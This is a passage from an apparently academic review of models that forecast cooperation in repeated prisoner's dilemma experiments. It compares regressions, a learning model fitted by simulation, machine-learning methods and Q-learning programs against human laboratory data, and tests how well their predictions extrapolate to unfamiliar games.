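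The six variables fell into three pairs, and the 95% confidence intervals could not separate the two members of a pair:

- δ and r2 had very large positive effects.
- A random ending (*infinite*) and r1 had moderately large positive effects.
- Noise (*error*) and random payoffs (*risk*) had negative effects.

Nay and Vorobeychik were surprised that r2 mattered more than r1, because researchers have long used r1 as an index of how much a payoff table favours cooperation. A second method, based on standardised regression coefficients for the ranks, gave qualitatively the same results.

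The confidence intervals are too narrow. Nay and Vorobeychik fitted the model once and then simulated from it, so the intervals reflect the random choice of invented games but not the uncertainty in the coefficients, which were estimated from only thirty real games.

### Most of the invented games lie outside the data

The highest noise level in the data is 0.125, so three quarters of the invented games have more noise than any real one. At the top of the range, 0.5, a player's visible move is random and gives the partner no information about what the player intended. Above 0.125, the model extends the trend it fitted at lower noise levels.

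A variable's range also affects its ranking. A partial correlation is stronger when the variable changes cooperation a lot relative to the remaining scatter, and a variable can change cooperation more over a wider range. Suppose the partial correlation for noise were −0.6 over the range from 0 to 0.5. With the same trend and scatter, it would be only about −0.18 over the range from 0 to 0.125.

Some of the payoffs may violate Nay and Vorobeychik's own definition of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which requires r2 to be above 0.5. If r1 and r2 are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 with r1 below r2, a quarter of the draws have r2 below 0.5. In those games, two players who take turns exploiting each other earn more than two who always cooperate.

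Only about 8% of the invented games have r1, r2, δ and noise all within the observed ranges. The ranking therefore mostly describes how the equations behave where there are no data to check them.

### Effects within a study and differences between studies

An experimenter can measure the effect of a rule by randomly assigning people from one pool to versions of the game that differ only in that rule. Any difference in cooperation beyond what chance would produce is then an effect of the rule. Comparing games from different laboratories gives weaker evidence, because the participants, instructions and amount of practice also differ. A regression on pooled data uses both kinds of comparison without distinguishing them.

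The second kind can be misleading, as the example of noise shows. Cooperation averaged 55% in the five noisy games and 38% in the other 25, but noise may not explain the difference. All five noisy games come from *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, which used long games, often with favourable payoffs. In the paper's three games with identical payoffs and length, people cooperated 74% of the time without noise, 78% when the computer reversed one choice in sixteen, and 57% when it reversed one in eight.

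The regression adjusts for payoffs and length, and it estimates that noise lowers cooperation. It cannot adjust for any differences in that laboratory that the variables don't record, so the *error* coefficient includes part of their effect. This confounding affects some variables more than others. The next table includes only within-study comparisons in which the other coded variables stay the same.

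| Change | Where it occurs | Change in cooperation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| δ from 1/2 to 3/4 | Dal Bó, four pairs of games | +5 to +12 |
| δ from 1/2 to 3/4 | Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment, three pairs | +10, +41, +41 |
| Fixed to random ending | Dal Bó, four pairs | +11 to +18 |
| r1 up by 0.22 or 0.29 | Friedman and Oprea, two pairs | +27, +29 |
| r2 up by 0.11 | Dal Bó, four pairs | +1 to +8 |
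| Noise from 0 to 0.125 | Fudenberg and colleagues, one pair | −17 |
| Certain to random payoffs | Bereby-Meyer and Roth; Kunreuther and colleagues | −25, −26 |
| *continuous* from 0 to 1 | Nowhere | – |

The directions of the effects agree with the model's, but the sizes of the payoff effects do not. An increase of 0.1 in r1 goes with 10 to 12 points more cooperation in Friedman and Oprea's games, while the same increase in r2 goes with about 2.5 points on average in Dal Bó's. In the other two studies with several payoff tables, r1 and r2 always rise together, so their data cannot be used to separate the two effects. The larger effect of r2 in the model must therefore come largely from comparisons between laboratories, or from extrapolating the equations beyond the data.

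The evidence for δ is stronger, but only two studies vary it, and both compare 1/2 with 3/4. The values 0.875 and 0.9 occur in the other six studies, each of which uses a single value. The model's estimate of δ's effect above 3/4 therefore depends entirely on differences between laboratories, and 40% of the invented games have a δ in that range.

One way to check for confounding is to compare the pooled estimates for first-round cooperation in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey with those that give each paper its own constant. By the fifteenth match, an increase of 0.1 in δ raised cooperation by about 9 points in the pooled estimate and 16 points with separate constants, so differences between papers had masked part of the effect.

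For r2, the same check gives a much less favourable answer. Raising r2 while r1 stays the same means lowering g, the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, and raising ℓ, the loss from cooperating with a defector, by equal amounts. The survey's estimates, in percentage points per unit, imply the following:

| Estimate | Effect of g | Effect of ℓ | Net effect of g down and ℓ up by one |
|---|---|---|---|
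| Match 7, pooled | −12.2 | −8.4 | +3.8 |
| Match 7, constant for each paper | −9.4 | −13.7 | −4.3 |
| Match 15, pooled | −15.6 | −14.4 | +1.2 |
| Match 15, constant for each paper | −14.0 | −24.5 | −10.5 |

The net effect of a higher r2 is slightly positive in the pooled data but negative when each paper has its own constant. These figures cover only opening moves in one kind of game, and the fifteenth match includes just 14 combinations of rules, so they do not establish that a higher r2 reduces cooperation. But they also do not support the idea that raising r2 is one of the two strongest ways to increase cooperation.

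Nay and Vorobeychik recognised the problem for *continuous*, which did not vary within any experiment, so they set it to 0 in every invented game. Its coefficient would be a poor guide to continuous time anyway. When Friedman and Oprea let people switch moves freely during a 60-second match, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most cases, whereas cooperation in their four eight-step games was between 27% and 62%.

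Nay and Vorobeychik also infer that the expected length of a game matters about equally whether its ending is fixed or random, because the interaction between δ and a random ending was the least important term in the model's second equation. This inference holds up reasonably well in Dal Bó's experiment, where going from two rounds to four raised cooperation by 12 points in both fixed-length pairs, and by 12 and 5 points in the pairs with random endings.

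### Forcing the first move

In the simulations with fixed opening moves, later cooperation in an average game was 18% after universal defection and 68% after universal cooperation. Favourable rules raised the 18% to 43%, half of the gap, and unfavourable rules lowered the 68% to 35%, about two thirds of it. Nay and Vorobeychik do not report the opposite combinations (favourable rules after cooperation, unfavourable after defection), so we cannot tell whether the opening matters more under some rules than others. The average game is also a mathematical construction, since a real game's ending cannot be partly fixed and partly random.

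Fudenberg and colleagues found that people used a wide variety of strategies, so people made to cooperate may not then behave like those who chose to. Suppose half of a group plays Tit for Tat and half plays Always Defect. In ordinary play, only pairs of Tit for Tat players both cooperate, and they always continue, so a model fitted to this group would predict 100% cooperation after mutual cooperation. If everyone were forced to cooperate in round 1, the defectors would defect again in round 2 and their Tit for Tat partners would follow in round 3. Cooperation would settle at 25%, because only a quarter of the pairs consist of two Tit for Tat players.

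The collection's data from Friedman and Oprea's sessions could help test this. The computer chose the starting moves at random, so a researcher could compare pairs that started in mutual cooperation with pairs that started in mutual defection. However, a partner's voluntary cooperation might have a larger effect than a randomly assigned start, because it reveals something about the partner.

Models also differ in what they predict after a forced opening. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder assume that the rules affect only the first round of a match and that later moves depend on the outcome of the round before. If everyone cooperated in round 1, later cooperation would therefore be the same in a favourable game as in an unfavourable one. Nay and Vorobeychik's model instead predicts that it would be 68% in an average game and 35% in an unfavourable one. An experiment that assigned opening moves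 at random under several sets of rules could show which prediction is more accurate.

### From games to institutions

The long-term aim of this work is to design institutions. In an earlier paper, Nay described searching for the games with the most simulated cooperation using genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and alter the best candidates found so far. He meant the results to suggest hypotheses for testing in real social dilemmas. Such a search needs care because it favours games where the model overestimates cooperation, as well as games where people really would cooperate.

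For a village water system that depends on voluntary maintenance, Nay and Vorobeychik ask whether a policy should increase the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection, or its advantage over being the only one who cooperates. They conclude from the ranking of r2 above r1 that the second is more important. But a policy changes payoffs, and most changes to a payoff move both ratios. Here is what happens to the game with T = 50, R = 40, P = 25 and S = 12:

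| Change | r1 | r2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Reward for mutual cooperation up 5 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Temptation to defect down 5 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Payoff from mutual defection down 5 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Payoff to a lone cooperator up 5 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

A larger reward for mutual cooperation raises both ratios equally, so for that policy it makes no difference which ratio matters more. It does make a difference for a policy that compensates households who pay when their neighbours do not, because compensation raises r1 but lowers r2. If the effect of r2 per unit is more than 1.5 times that of r1, the model will predict that compensation reduces cooperation. Taken literally, the advice to widen the gap between the payoffs from mutual and lone cooperation would favour making lone cooperators worse off. But in most of the estimates in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, people cooperated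 less when the loss from cooperating alone was larger.

Nay and Vorobeychik describe models like theirs as a starting point for policy whose "specifics need to be tailored to the circumstance", and they say the approach requires enough behavioural data from a variety of policies. They do not propose applying the fitted coefficients directly. The model's data come from anonymous pairs playing for small stakes, whereas a village has many households that know each other and can talk.

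To justify a policy on this basis, a researcher would first have to show what δ and the payoffs correspond to in the village, and refit the model to behaviour in similar places. Comparisons within studies should also show that the rule has an effect, as they do for δ between 1/2 and 3/4. The researcher could then record a forecast of the new policy's effect, introduce the policy in randomly chosen villages, and compare the forecast with the difference in maintenance between those villages and the rest.

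## Does a model of how players learn predict better than a regression?

Nay and Vorobeychik's regression has no variable for experience, although cooperation often rises or falls greatly over a session. A learning model is meant to predict such changes by specifying how a player's past payoffs affect their next choice.

Ido Erev and Alvin Roth's 1998 paper *Predicting How People Play Games* tested this approach on held-out games. They collected experiments in which people played the same game at least 100 times and the only equilibrium required players to randomise between actions. In the simplest version of their model, each action has a strength that grows by the payoff the action earns, and players choose each action with probability proportional to its strength. Erev and Roth simulated each experiment with parameters estimated from the others. Even a one-parameter version predicted behaviour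 better than equilibrium theory.

This kind of learning is harder in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating benefits a player only by influencing what the partner does later.

### Learning which action pays

The learning model that Nay and Vorobeychik tested is functional experience-weighted attraction (fEWA), which Ho, Camerer and Chong published in 2007. It gives each action an attraction, A, and updates it after every round:

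A(t) = (φ × N × A(t−1) + w × π) / (φ × N + 1)

π is the payoff that the action earned, or would have earned, against the partner's actual move. The weight w is 1 for the action the player chose and between 0 and 1 for the other action. N measures how much experience the player has, and φ is the share of it that still counts. The model is called "functional" because it recalculates quantities such as φ and w from the player's experience instead of treating them as fixed parameters.

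The difference between the two attractions gives the chance of cooperating:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(A_C − A_D)))

The parameter λ sets how strongly players respond to that difference.

Suppose both attractions start at 30, φ × N is 1, and two players cooperate in the game with T = 50 and R = 40. The attraction of cooperating rises to (30 + 40)/2 = 35. If players give full weight to the payoff they missed (w = 1), the attraction of defecting rises to (30 + 50)/2 = 40. The model then predicts that defection is more likely than cooperation, whereas real players almost always keep cooperating after mutual cooperation.

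This may be why fEWA barely beat the baseline in Nay and Vorobeychik's test. It predicted 62% of later choices correctly, and its correlation for time paths was only 0.24. They attribute its poor first-round forecasts to its inability to use the game variables.

But simple rules that also ignore the missing variables can predict later choices well from the last round's moves, so the missing variables don't explain why fEWA forecasts those choices poorly. A more likely reason is that fEWA models how players learn which action earns more, not how partners reciprocate.

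### Learning between matches

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder assume that people learn how to open a match, and that their later moves follow fixed responses to the previous round. The chance that a player cooperates in the first round of match s is

p(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−(α + β × ΔRD + e(s))))

The term e(s) is the player's experience, which starts at zero and changes after every match:

e(s) = e(s−1) + λ × a(s−1) × V(s−1)

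Here a is 1 if the player opened the previous match with cooperation and −1 if with defection. V is the player's total payoff from that match in the rescaled units, where a round pays 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1+g for defecting alone and −ℓ for cooperating alone. A positive total makes the player more likely to repeat that opening move, and a negative total more likely to switch.

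After the first round, all players in all games use the same three probabilities. The model therefore has six parameters:

| Parameter | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| α | Starting tendency to cooperate when ΔRD is 0 | −0.268 |
| β | Direct effect of ΔRD | 1.291 |
| λ | Strength of learning | 0.182 |
| σCC | Chance of cooperating after mutual cooperation | 0.995 |
| σCD/DC | Chance of cooperating after only one player cooperated | 0.355 |
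| σDD | Chance of cooperating after mutual defection | 0.012 |

These estimates make simulated matches more persistent than the average response rates in the data would make them. A simulated pair that has just cooperated has a 99% chance (0.995²) of cooperating again, compared with 93% at the observed rates. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder fitted the values to time paths rather than single choices.

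They illustrate the learning rule with a game in which g = ℓ = 2 and δ = 0.8. The risk-dominance threshold is also 0.8, so ΔRD is 0, and 43.3% of players cooperate in the first round of their first match. Suppose that match lasts five rounds, the expected length. The first two rows below are their example, and the other two are calculated with the same equations.

| What happens in the first match | Total payoff | Change in e | Chance of opening the next match with cooperation |
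|---|---|---|---|
| Both players cooperate throughout | 5 | +0.91 | 65.6% |
| The player defects on a cooperator, then both defect | 3 | −0.55 | 30.6% |
| The player cooperates with a defector, then both defect | −2 | −0.36 | 34.7% |
| Both players defect throughout | 0 | 0 | 43.3% |

A single successful defection makes both players less likely to cooperate next time, because the defector has learned that defecting is rewarded and the partner has learned that cooperating leads to a loss. A match in which both players always defect has no effect in this model because its payoff is zero.

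Longer matches have larger effects because V is a total. In the same game, two rounds of mutual cooperation would raise the chance of cooperating next time to 52%, and twenty would raise it to 97%. This fits earlier findings that people cooperate more after unusually long matches. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tried using the average payoff per round instead, but that version fitted worse.

The direct effect of the rules is small. Increasing ΔRD from 0 to 0.3 raises cooperation in the first round of the first match only from 43% to 53%. In the model, experience accounts for about 88% of the variation between games in opening cooperation by the last match of a session. The rules still have a large indirect effect, because they determine the payoffs players learn from.

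### Fitting the model by simulation

No formula gives the cooperation rates that these equations produce over a whole session. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder therefore estimate the six parameters by simulation:

1. Choose trial values for the parameters.
2. Simulate a large population of players without experience, and pair them at random for each match. Use the same number of matches, with the same lengths, as in the real session.
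3. After each match, update the simulated players' experience from their simulated payoffs.
4. Compare the simulated cooperation rate in every round of every match with the real rate, and calculate the MSE over the calibration sessions.
5. Repeat with other values and keep those with the lowest error.

They use the same random draws for every set of trial values, so that no set looks best just because its draws were lucky. To avoid settling on a poor solution, they run 30 separate searches and compare the results in a new simulation with 3,000 players.

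The forecast for a held-out session comes from the same simulation, run with the fitted values. It uses the session's actual match lengths but no data on what people did in it. A forecaster who did not know the lengths in advance would have to simulate them too, which would add some error.

In their online appendix, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tested the procedure on sessions simulated with either their own model or one in which players learn which fixed strategy to use. They then fitted both models to the simulated data. The model that had generated the data was significantly better in at least 98% of the comparisons when all simulated players had the same parameters, and in 71% when the parameters varied widely between players. The other model was never significantly better.

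### Accuracy on held-out sessions

Ten-fold cross-validation on the 161 sessions gave these errors:

| Forecast | Averages: MSE | Averages: RMSE | Time paths: MSE | Time paths: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0517 | 22.7 points | 0.0775 | 27.8 points |
| Regression on ΔRD | 0.0189 | 13.7 | 0.0398 | 19.9 |
| Best machine-learning method | 0.0143 | 12.0 | 0.0316 | 17.8 |
| Learning model | 0.0138 | 11.7 | 0.0309 | 17.6 |

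The best machine-learning method for averages was Lasso, a linear regression that shrinks weak coefficients towards zero. For time paths it was gradient boosting.

The learning model predicts clearly better than a regression on ΔRD alone. For average cooperation, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in MSE runs from 0.0023 to 0.0079. The learning model's MSE is only 0.0005 lower than Lasso's, and the difference isn't significant, with an interval from 0.0022 in favour of the learning model to 0.0012 in favour of Lasso. For time paths, the difference between the learning model and gradient boosting isn't significant either.

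Much of the gain over the ΔRD regression may come from extra information rather than from modelling learning. The machine-learning methods also used the separate payoff parameters, the number of matches, and measures of whether matches ran longer than expected. An ordinary linear regression, apparently with the same variables, had an MSE of 0.0153, closing about 70% of the gap between the ΔRD regression and the learning model. A regression with suitable variables therefore predicts almost as well as the learning model for new sessions of familiar games.

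These results don't show whether the learning model would predict better than Nay and Vorobeychik's regression. Neither paper tests the other's model, and an RMSE of 11.7 points on one collection of games isn't directly comparable to 12.6 points on another.

A test of next-choice prediction in the appendix comes closer to comparing a learning model with a regression. One of the models tested resembles a simplified version of Nay and Vorobeychik's regression, with cooperation depending on ΔRD and the previous round's moves. That model's average loss per choice was 0.360. Adding learning about the first round reduced the loss to 0.319 and raised accuracy from 83.8% to 87.6%.

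Some of this improvement may reflect stable differences between people. Someone who always cooperates builds up experience that predicts more cooperation, even without learning anything. When the models allowed for three types of player, adding learning reduced the loss by less, from 0.294 to 0.280.

Gradient boosting had a loss of 0.222, far better than any of the learning models. It typically gave a player's actual choice a probability of 80%, compared with 73% for the main learning model. The learning model's simplicity makes its predictions only slightly worse for a session's average, but considerably worse for one person's next move.

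### Why richer versions did not help

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tried many extensions and alternatives. For average cooperation, the results included:

| Version | MSE |
|---|---|
| Two types of player | 0.0136 |
| Main model | 0.0138 |
| Learning after every kind of outcome, not only about the first round | 0.0139 |
| Later responses that depend on ΔRD | 0.0140 |
| Older experience fades | 0.0143 |
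| Players learn whether Always Defect, Grim or Tit for Tat pays best | 0.0175 |
| Players form beliefs about how many partners use Tit for Tat | 0.0191 |

The version with two types has seven more parameters but predicts only slightly better, and the difference is not significant. The two models in which players choose between fixed strategies predict significantly worse than the main model, even though both allow for occasional mistakes.

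The extensions mostly add detail to later rounds, where there is little to gain. When predicting time paths, the main model had an MSE of 0.0261 in first rounds, compared with 0.0310 for gradient boosting. In later rounds their MSEs were almost equal, at 0.0329 and 0.0327. In another test, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder kept the model's first-round forecasts but replaced the rest of each match with the average cooperation that follows each opening outcome. The MSE for session averages rose only to 0.0139.

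Identical players can also come to behave very differently in the model, because chance gives them different partners and payoffs. Experimenters often estimate what share of participants use each strategy. In the game with R = 40 and δ = 3/4, this method assigned 9% of real players to Always Defect and 31% to Tit for Tat. For simulated players who all had the same six parameters, the shares were 14% and 34%. A mixture of strategies in the data is therefore weak evidence that people came to the laboratory with different strategies.

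### How much is left to predict?

An error of 12 points may seem large, but even a perfect model could not predict chance differences between sessions. A measure called completeness, which Fudenberg, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan introduced in 2022, takes this into account:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − irreducible error)

The irreducible error is the error that the best possible forecast from the same information would still make. Estimating it requires many sessions with the same rules, and Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder did not have enough data, so they instead report that the model removes 73.3% of the constant forecast's MSE. The completeness would be 73.3% if the irreducible error were zero, so the true completeness must be higher. With an irreducible error of 0.01, for example, it would be 91%.

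The artificial data suggest that 0.01 is a reasonable guess for the lowest MSE a model could achieve. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder generated sessions from the learning model and then fitted the same model to them. Even though the model was correct, its MSE on held-out sessions was 0.0101, apparently for average cooperation, which is a typical error of about 10 percentage points. This calculation assumes that real people behave like the simulated ones, so it can't establish how complete the model is.

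Real sessions with the same rules do differ considerably. The variance of average cooperation between them was 0.0145 in the first half of a session and 0.0196 in the second half, equivalent to standard deviations of 12 and 14 points. Some of this variation is predictable, for example from match lengths. The simulated sessions show a similar spread:

| Type of game | Middle 90% of real sessions | Middle 90% of simulated sessions |
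|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 3–26% | 8–29% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium, but ΔRD is negative | 3–30% | 10–29% |
| ΔRD from 0 to 0.15 | 15–70% | 21–65% |
| ΔRD from 0.15 to 0.3 | 30–74% | 26–67% |
| ΔRD above 0.3 | 44–83% | 53–85% |

The spread is widest where ΔRD is slightly positive. In those games, players who open with cooperation earn about as much on average as players who open with defection, so a few lucky or unlucky early matches can push a whole group towards either choice.

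Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated how long such differences would last. They used Dal Bó and Fréchette's game with R = 48 and δ = 1/2, where ΔRD is 0.11, and let groups of 14 play 10,000 matches. The median group ended up cooperating 40% of the time, and the middle 90% of groups ranged from 0% to 79%. That range was 15% to 64% with 100 players per group and 24% to 60% with 1,000. When they also made every match last exactly the expected number of rounds, the range shrank to 44% to 49%, so most of the uncertainty in large groups came from the random lengths of matches.

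No laboratory has run close to 10,000 matches. Experience also never fades in the model, so the effects of early luck may last longer in the simulations than among real people.

Variation between real sessions makes any forecasting model harder to fit and to test. If an experiment has only one or two sessions of a game with a slightly positive ΔRD, the observed cooperation rate may be far from the average over many sessions. A regression fitted to such rates partly fits chance variation, and a forecast that misses one of them may still be close to the game's average.

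### Different payoffs with the same ΔRD

ΔRD depends on the payoffs only through g+ℓ, but the learning model also uses the payoffs separately when players update their experience. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated games with g+ℓ fixed at 3, varying g−ℓ and choosing δ so that ΔRD was 0, 0.1 or 0.2. Increasing g−ℓ lowered predicted cooperation when ΔRD was high and raised it when ΔRD was low.

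The updating rule may explain why. When most partners cooperate, a player who opens with defection usually earns 1+g in the first round, so a higher g strongly reinforces defection. When most partners defect, a player who opens with cooperation usually loses ℓ, so a lower ℓ discourages cooperation less.

This prediction differs from the ranking in Nay and Vorobeychik's sensitivity analysis. With g+ℓ fixed at 3, r1 is always 0.25, and raising g−ℓ lowers r2. In their analysis, r2 had a strong positive effect on cooperation on average over all the invented games. In the learning model, a higher r2 increases cooperation only when ΔRD is high enough, and otherwise reduces it.

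There are too few experiments with the same ΔRD and different payoffs to settle the question. Dal Bó's two payoff tables with the same r1 allow a small check. With random endings, the advantage of the higher r2 was 8 points at a ΔRD of −0.17 and 1 point at 0.08, whereas the learning model's simulations suggest it should be larger at 0.08. But these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and a ΔRD of −0.17 is outside the range of the simulations.

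### Can learning algorithms predict people without human data?

Both models so far need human choices to estimate their parameters. Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared people with q-learners, which are computer programs that learn by trial and error. A q-learner stores an estimate, Q, of the long-run value of each action after each possible outcome of the previous round. After every move, it updates one of these estimates:

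new Q = old Q + learning rate × (payoff + δ × best Q in the next round − old Q)

The program usually chooses the action with the higher Q, but occasionally picks one at random to explore. Unlike fEWA, it includes the value of later rounds, so it can learn that defecting now makes those rounds worse.

Schaefer had pairs of Q-learners play for a million rounds under 150,000 combinations of game rules and program settings, with 100 runs of each. Schaefer measured the share of pairs that learned cooperative strategies, meaning ones that restore cooperation after mutual defection and do not let one player exploit the other most of the time.

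The human data came from 24 games in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, all of which allow cooperation as an equilibrium. Schaefer matched each game to the simulated cases with the most similar incentives, then compared the share of cooperative strategies in those cases with the share of people who cooperated in the first round of their seventh match. The correlation was above 0.8 and remained so in later matches, although fewer games had data for those.

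This result is striking for programs that had no human data, but less impressive as a forecast, because a single number calculated from the rules may order games about as well. The regression on that number, ΔRD, removed 63% of the baseline's MSE on held-out sessions, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8. A share of cooperative strategies also differs from a cooperation rate. For example, Schaefer counts a pair that alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection as cooperative, but not a pair that uses Grim.

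Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared the actual cooperation rates. They used twelve games, with R at 32, 40 or 48 and δ at 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. Four of the combinations had no human data, so they ran new experiments with 240 participants. Cooperation generally increased with R and δ for both people and q-learners, but the levels were very different. With the standard program settings, people cooperated more in all twelve games, and significantly more in eight. The table shows the difference in percentage points:

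| δ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 21 | 42 |
| 0.75 | 19 | 59 | 37 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 41 | 23 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 27 | 28 |

Using the q-learners' cooperation rates to forecast human cooperation in these games would give an RMSE of 32 percentage points. For comparison, the constant forecast had an error of 23 points in Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's larger collection of games.

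Changing the q-learners' settings does not solve the problem. When Kasberger and colleagues made the programs explore much more, the programs cooperated 2 to 4 points more than people at δ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48. But the gap at δ = 0.95 with R = 32 grew from 14 to 44 points. A forecaster would need human data to choose the settings, and there may be no single choice that suits every game.

The programs also cooperated in different ways from people, who mostly used strategies like Tit for Tat and Grim. The q-learners sometimes learned Tit for Tat, but they also learned to repeat a move that had gone well and change one that had not, which people rarely do. When Kasberger and colleagues gave the programs new partners during training, as experimenters do with people, the programs' strategies changed but the gap in cooperation remained.

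A formula from Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, suggests how q-learners can order games much as people do and still be wrong about the level. It gives the δ above which q-learners that never stop exploring should spend most of their time using cooperative strategies. When exploration is very rare, the condition simplifies to

δ > (T + P − R − S)/(R − P) = g + ℓ

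The risk-dominance threshold for people, (g+ℓ)/(1+g+ℓ), also depends on g+ℓ but is always lower than the q-learners' threshold. With R = 48, the q-learners' threshold is 0.65 and the risk-dominance threshold is 0.39. With R = 40, the q-learners' threshold is 1.53, higher than any possible continuation probability, while the risk-dominance threshold is 0.61. People cooperated in 59% of their choices in that game at δ = 3/4. In Kasberger and colleagues' simulations, where exploration gradually stopped, the q-learners cooperated in fewer than 1%.

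## Do the predictions hold for games unlike those used for fitting?

The learning model and the best machine-learning methods are about equally accurate on held-out sessions of familiar games. Their accuracy differs much more on held-out games whose rules the calibration data do not cover.

### Inside and outside the range

Predicting a held-out game requires extrapolation if the game lies outside the range of the calibration games. This can happen even if each of its parameter values appears in some calibration game, because no calibration game may combine them. For example, Nay and Vorobeychik's collection has games with noise and games with δ = 1/2, but none with both.

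A decision tree, one of the flexible methods that Liang describes, shows how extrapolation can fail. It divides the games into regions with yes-or-no rules, such as "is ΔRD above 0.05?", and predicts the same cooperation rate everywhere in a region. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cooperation rises with ΔRD along a logistic curve. Four calibration games with ΔRD at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have cooperation rates of 40, 50, 60 and 69%. A tree with one region per game fits all four exactly, and a straight line fits them to within half a point. Their forecasts for three other games are:

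| ΔRD of the new game | True rate | Tree | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (inside the range) | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| −0.2 (just outside) | 23% | 40% | 21% |
| −0.6 (far outside) | 6% | 40% | −18% |

The tree's lowest region has no lower limit, so its forecast stays at 40% however unfavourable the game becomes. The line continues the trend, which works at first but eventually gives an impossible forecast. A logistic curve would get all three games right, but only because the true relationship invented for this example has the same shape. The four calibration games are almost no help in choosing between the line and the logistic curve.

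### Predicting one group of games from the others

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder divided their sessions into five groups, two with negative ΔRD and three with ΔRD of 0 to 0.15, 0.15 to 0.3, and above 0.3. To forecast each group, they drew ten random samples of sessions from the other four groups, fitted every method to each sample, and averaged the errors.

| Method | MSE, held-out sessions | MSE, held-out groups | RMSE, held-out groups |
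|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0517 | 0.0885 | 29.7 points |
| Boosted trees | 0.0147 | 0.0454 | 21.3 |
| Regression on δ, g and ℓ | 0.0196 | 0.0344 | 18.5 |
| Lasso | 0.0143 | 0.0267 | 16.3 |
| Regression on ΔRD | 0.0189 | 0.0255 | 16.0 |
| Support vector regression | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 15.3 |
| Learning model | 0.0138 | 0.0177 | 13.3 |

Every method did worse on new groups, but the learning model's error rose by 28%, while that of boosted trees tripled. In paired tests, the learning model did significantly better than every method except support vector regression, a machine-learning method that ignores errors below a set size. Subtracting the learning model's MSE from the other method's gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.0003 to 0.0122 for support vector regression and 0.0196 to 0.0361 for boosted trees.

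Support vector regression was the best machine-learning method in this test, but a forecaster could not have known that beforehand. Judging by scores from held-out sessions, they would have chosen Lasso to predict average cooperation and boosted trees to predict time paths.

The two simple regressions use the same information about the rules, since ΔRD is calculated from δ, g and ℓ. They were almost equally accurate on held-out sessions, but on held-out groups the regression with separate coefficients for δ, g and ℓ had an MSE about a third higher than the regression on ΔRD. The theory behind ΔRD fixes how much a change in g counts relative to a change in δ, so the regression on ΔRD does not have to estimate this from the calibration games.

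The learning model probably benefits in a similar way. A higher g raises the simulated payoff from defecting on a cooperator, and the model applies the same learning rate to that payoff as to any other. It has no coefficient for the effect of g on cooperation.

The learning model's error was larger in this test than on held-out sessions, even though it removed a larger share of the constant forecast's MSE (80.0%, compared with 73.3%). The share rose because the constant forecast was much worse in this test. It predicts the average of the other four groups, which is a poor guess for a group at either extreme.

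The test also mixes games with ΔRD above 0.3, which require extrapolation, with games with ΔRD between 0 and 0.3, which have calibration games on both sides. The scores combine all five groups, so they do not show how large the errors were at the extremes. The laboratories were not new, since the six games in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment fall into four of the five groups.

### Predicting longer sessions

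Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder also tested predictions for sessions longer than those used for fitting. They fitted each method to the first halves of the calibration sessions, then predicted average cooperation in the second halves of the held-out sessions.

| Method | MSE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0695 | 26.4 points |
| Lasso | 0.0284 | 16.9 |
| Support vector regression | 0.0282 | 16.8 |
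| Regression on ΔRD | 0.0281 | 16.8 |
| Boosted trees | 0.0254 | 15.9 |
| Learning model | 0.0220 | 14.8 |

The paper's main text describes the learning model as significantly better than the machine-learning methods, but the paired tests in its appendix support this only for Lasso and support vector regression. The interval for the comparison with boosted trees includes zero, running from 0.0076 in favour of the learning model to 0.0007 in favour of the trees.

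Boosted trees were the second best of the fitted methods here, although they were the worst on new groups of games. A tree predicts that matches beyond its data will resemble the last ones it covers. Assuming that behavior stays the same is reasonable once people have settled into a habit, but not when they face quite different payoffs.

This is a fairly mild test of extrapolation. The median session has 21 matches, but some have more than 60, so the first half of a long session covers more matches than the whole of a typical one. At most, the results support forecasts for sessions about twice as long as those in the data, and they offer little support for simulations of 10,000 matches.

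### Transfer error

Each of these results comes from dividing one collection of data in one way. In the 2025 version of their paper, Andrews and colleagues give a way to judge how large a method's error might be in a setting nobody has observed yet. They measure transfer error, which is a method's average loss in one domain after fitting to one or more others. A domain might be one group of participants or one set of games.

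Some domains are hard to predict for any method, so two ratios supplement the raw error. Transfer deterioration divides a method's error in the new domain by its error when refitted to that domain. Transfer shortfall divides the same numerator by the lowest error that any of the compared methods achieves when fitted to that domain.

The basic version assumes that the domains are exchangeable, as if they all came from the same source. The new domain may still turn out to be very different, as long as nothing known in advance sets it apart. Experimenters can break this assumption by deliberately choosing payoffs that earlier studies did not cover.

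Under the assumption, errors between observed domains indicate how large the error in a new one is likely to be. With 44 domains and one used for fitting at a time, the calculation is:

1. Fit the method to each domain and test it on each of the other 43, which gives 44 × 43 = 1,892 errors.
2. Find the 5th and 95th percentiles of these errors.
3. Use them as the ends of a forecast interval for the error in a new domain.

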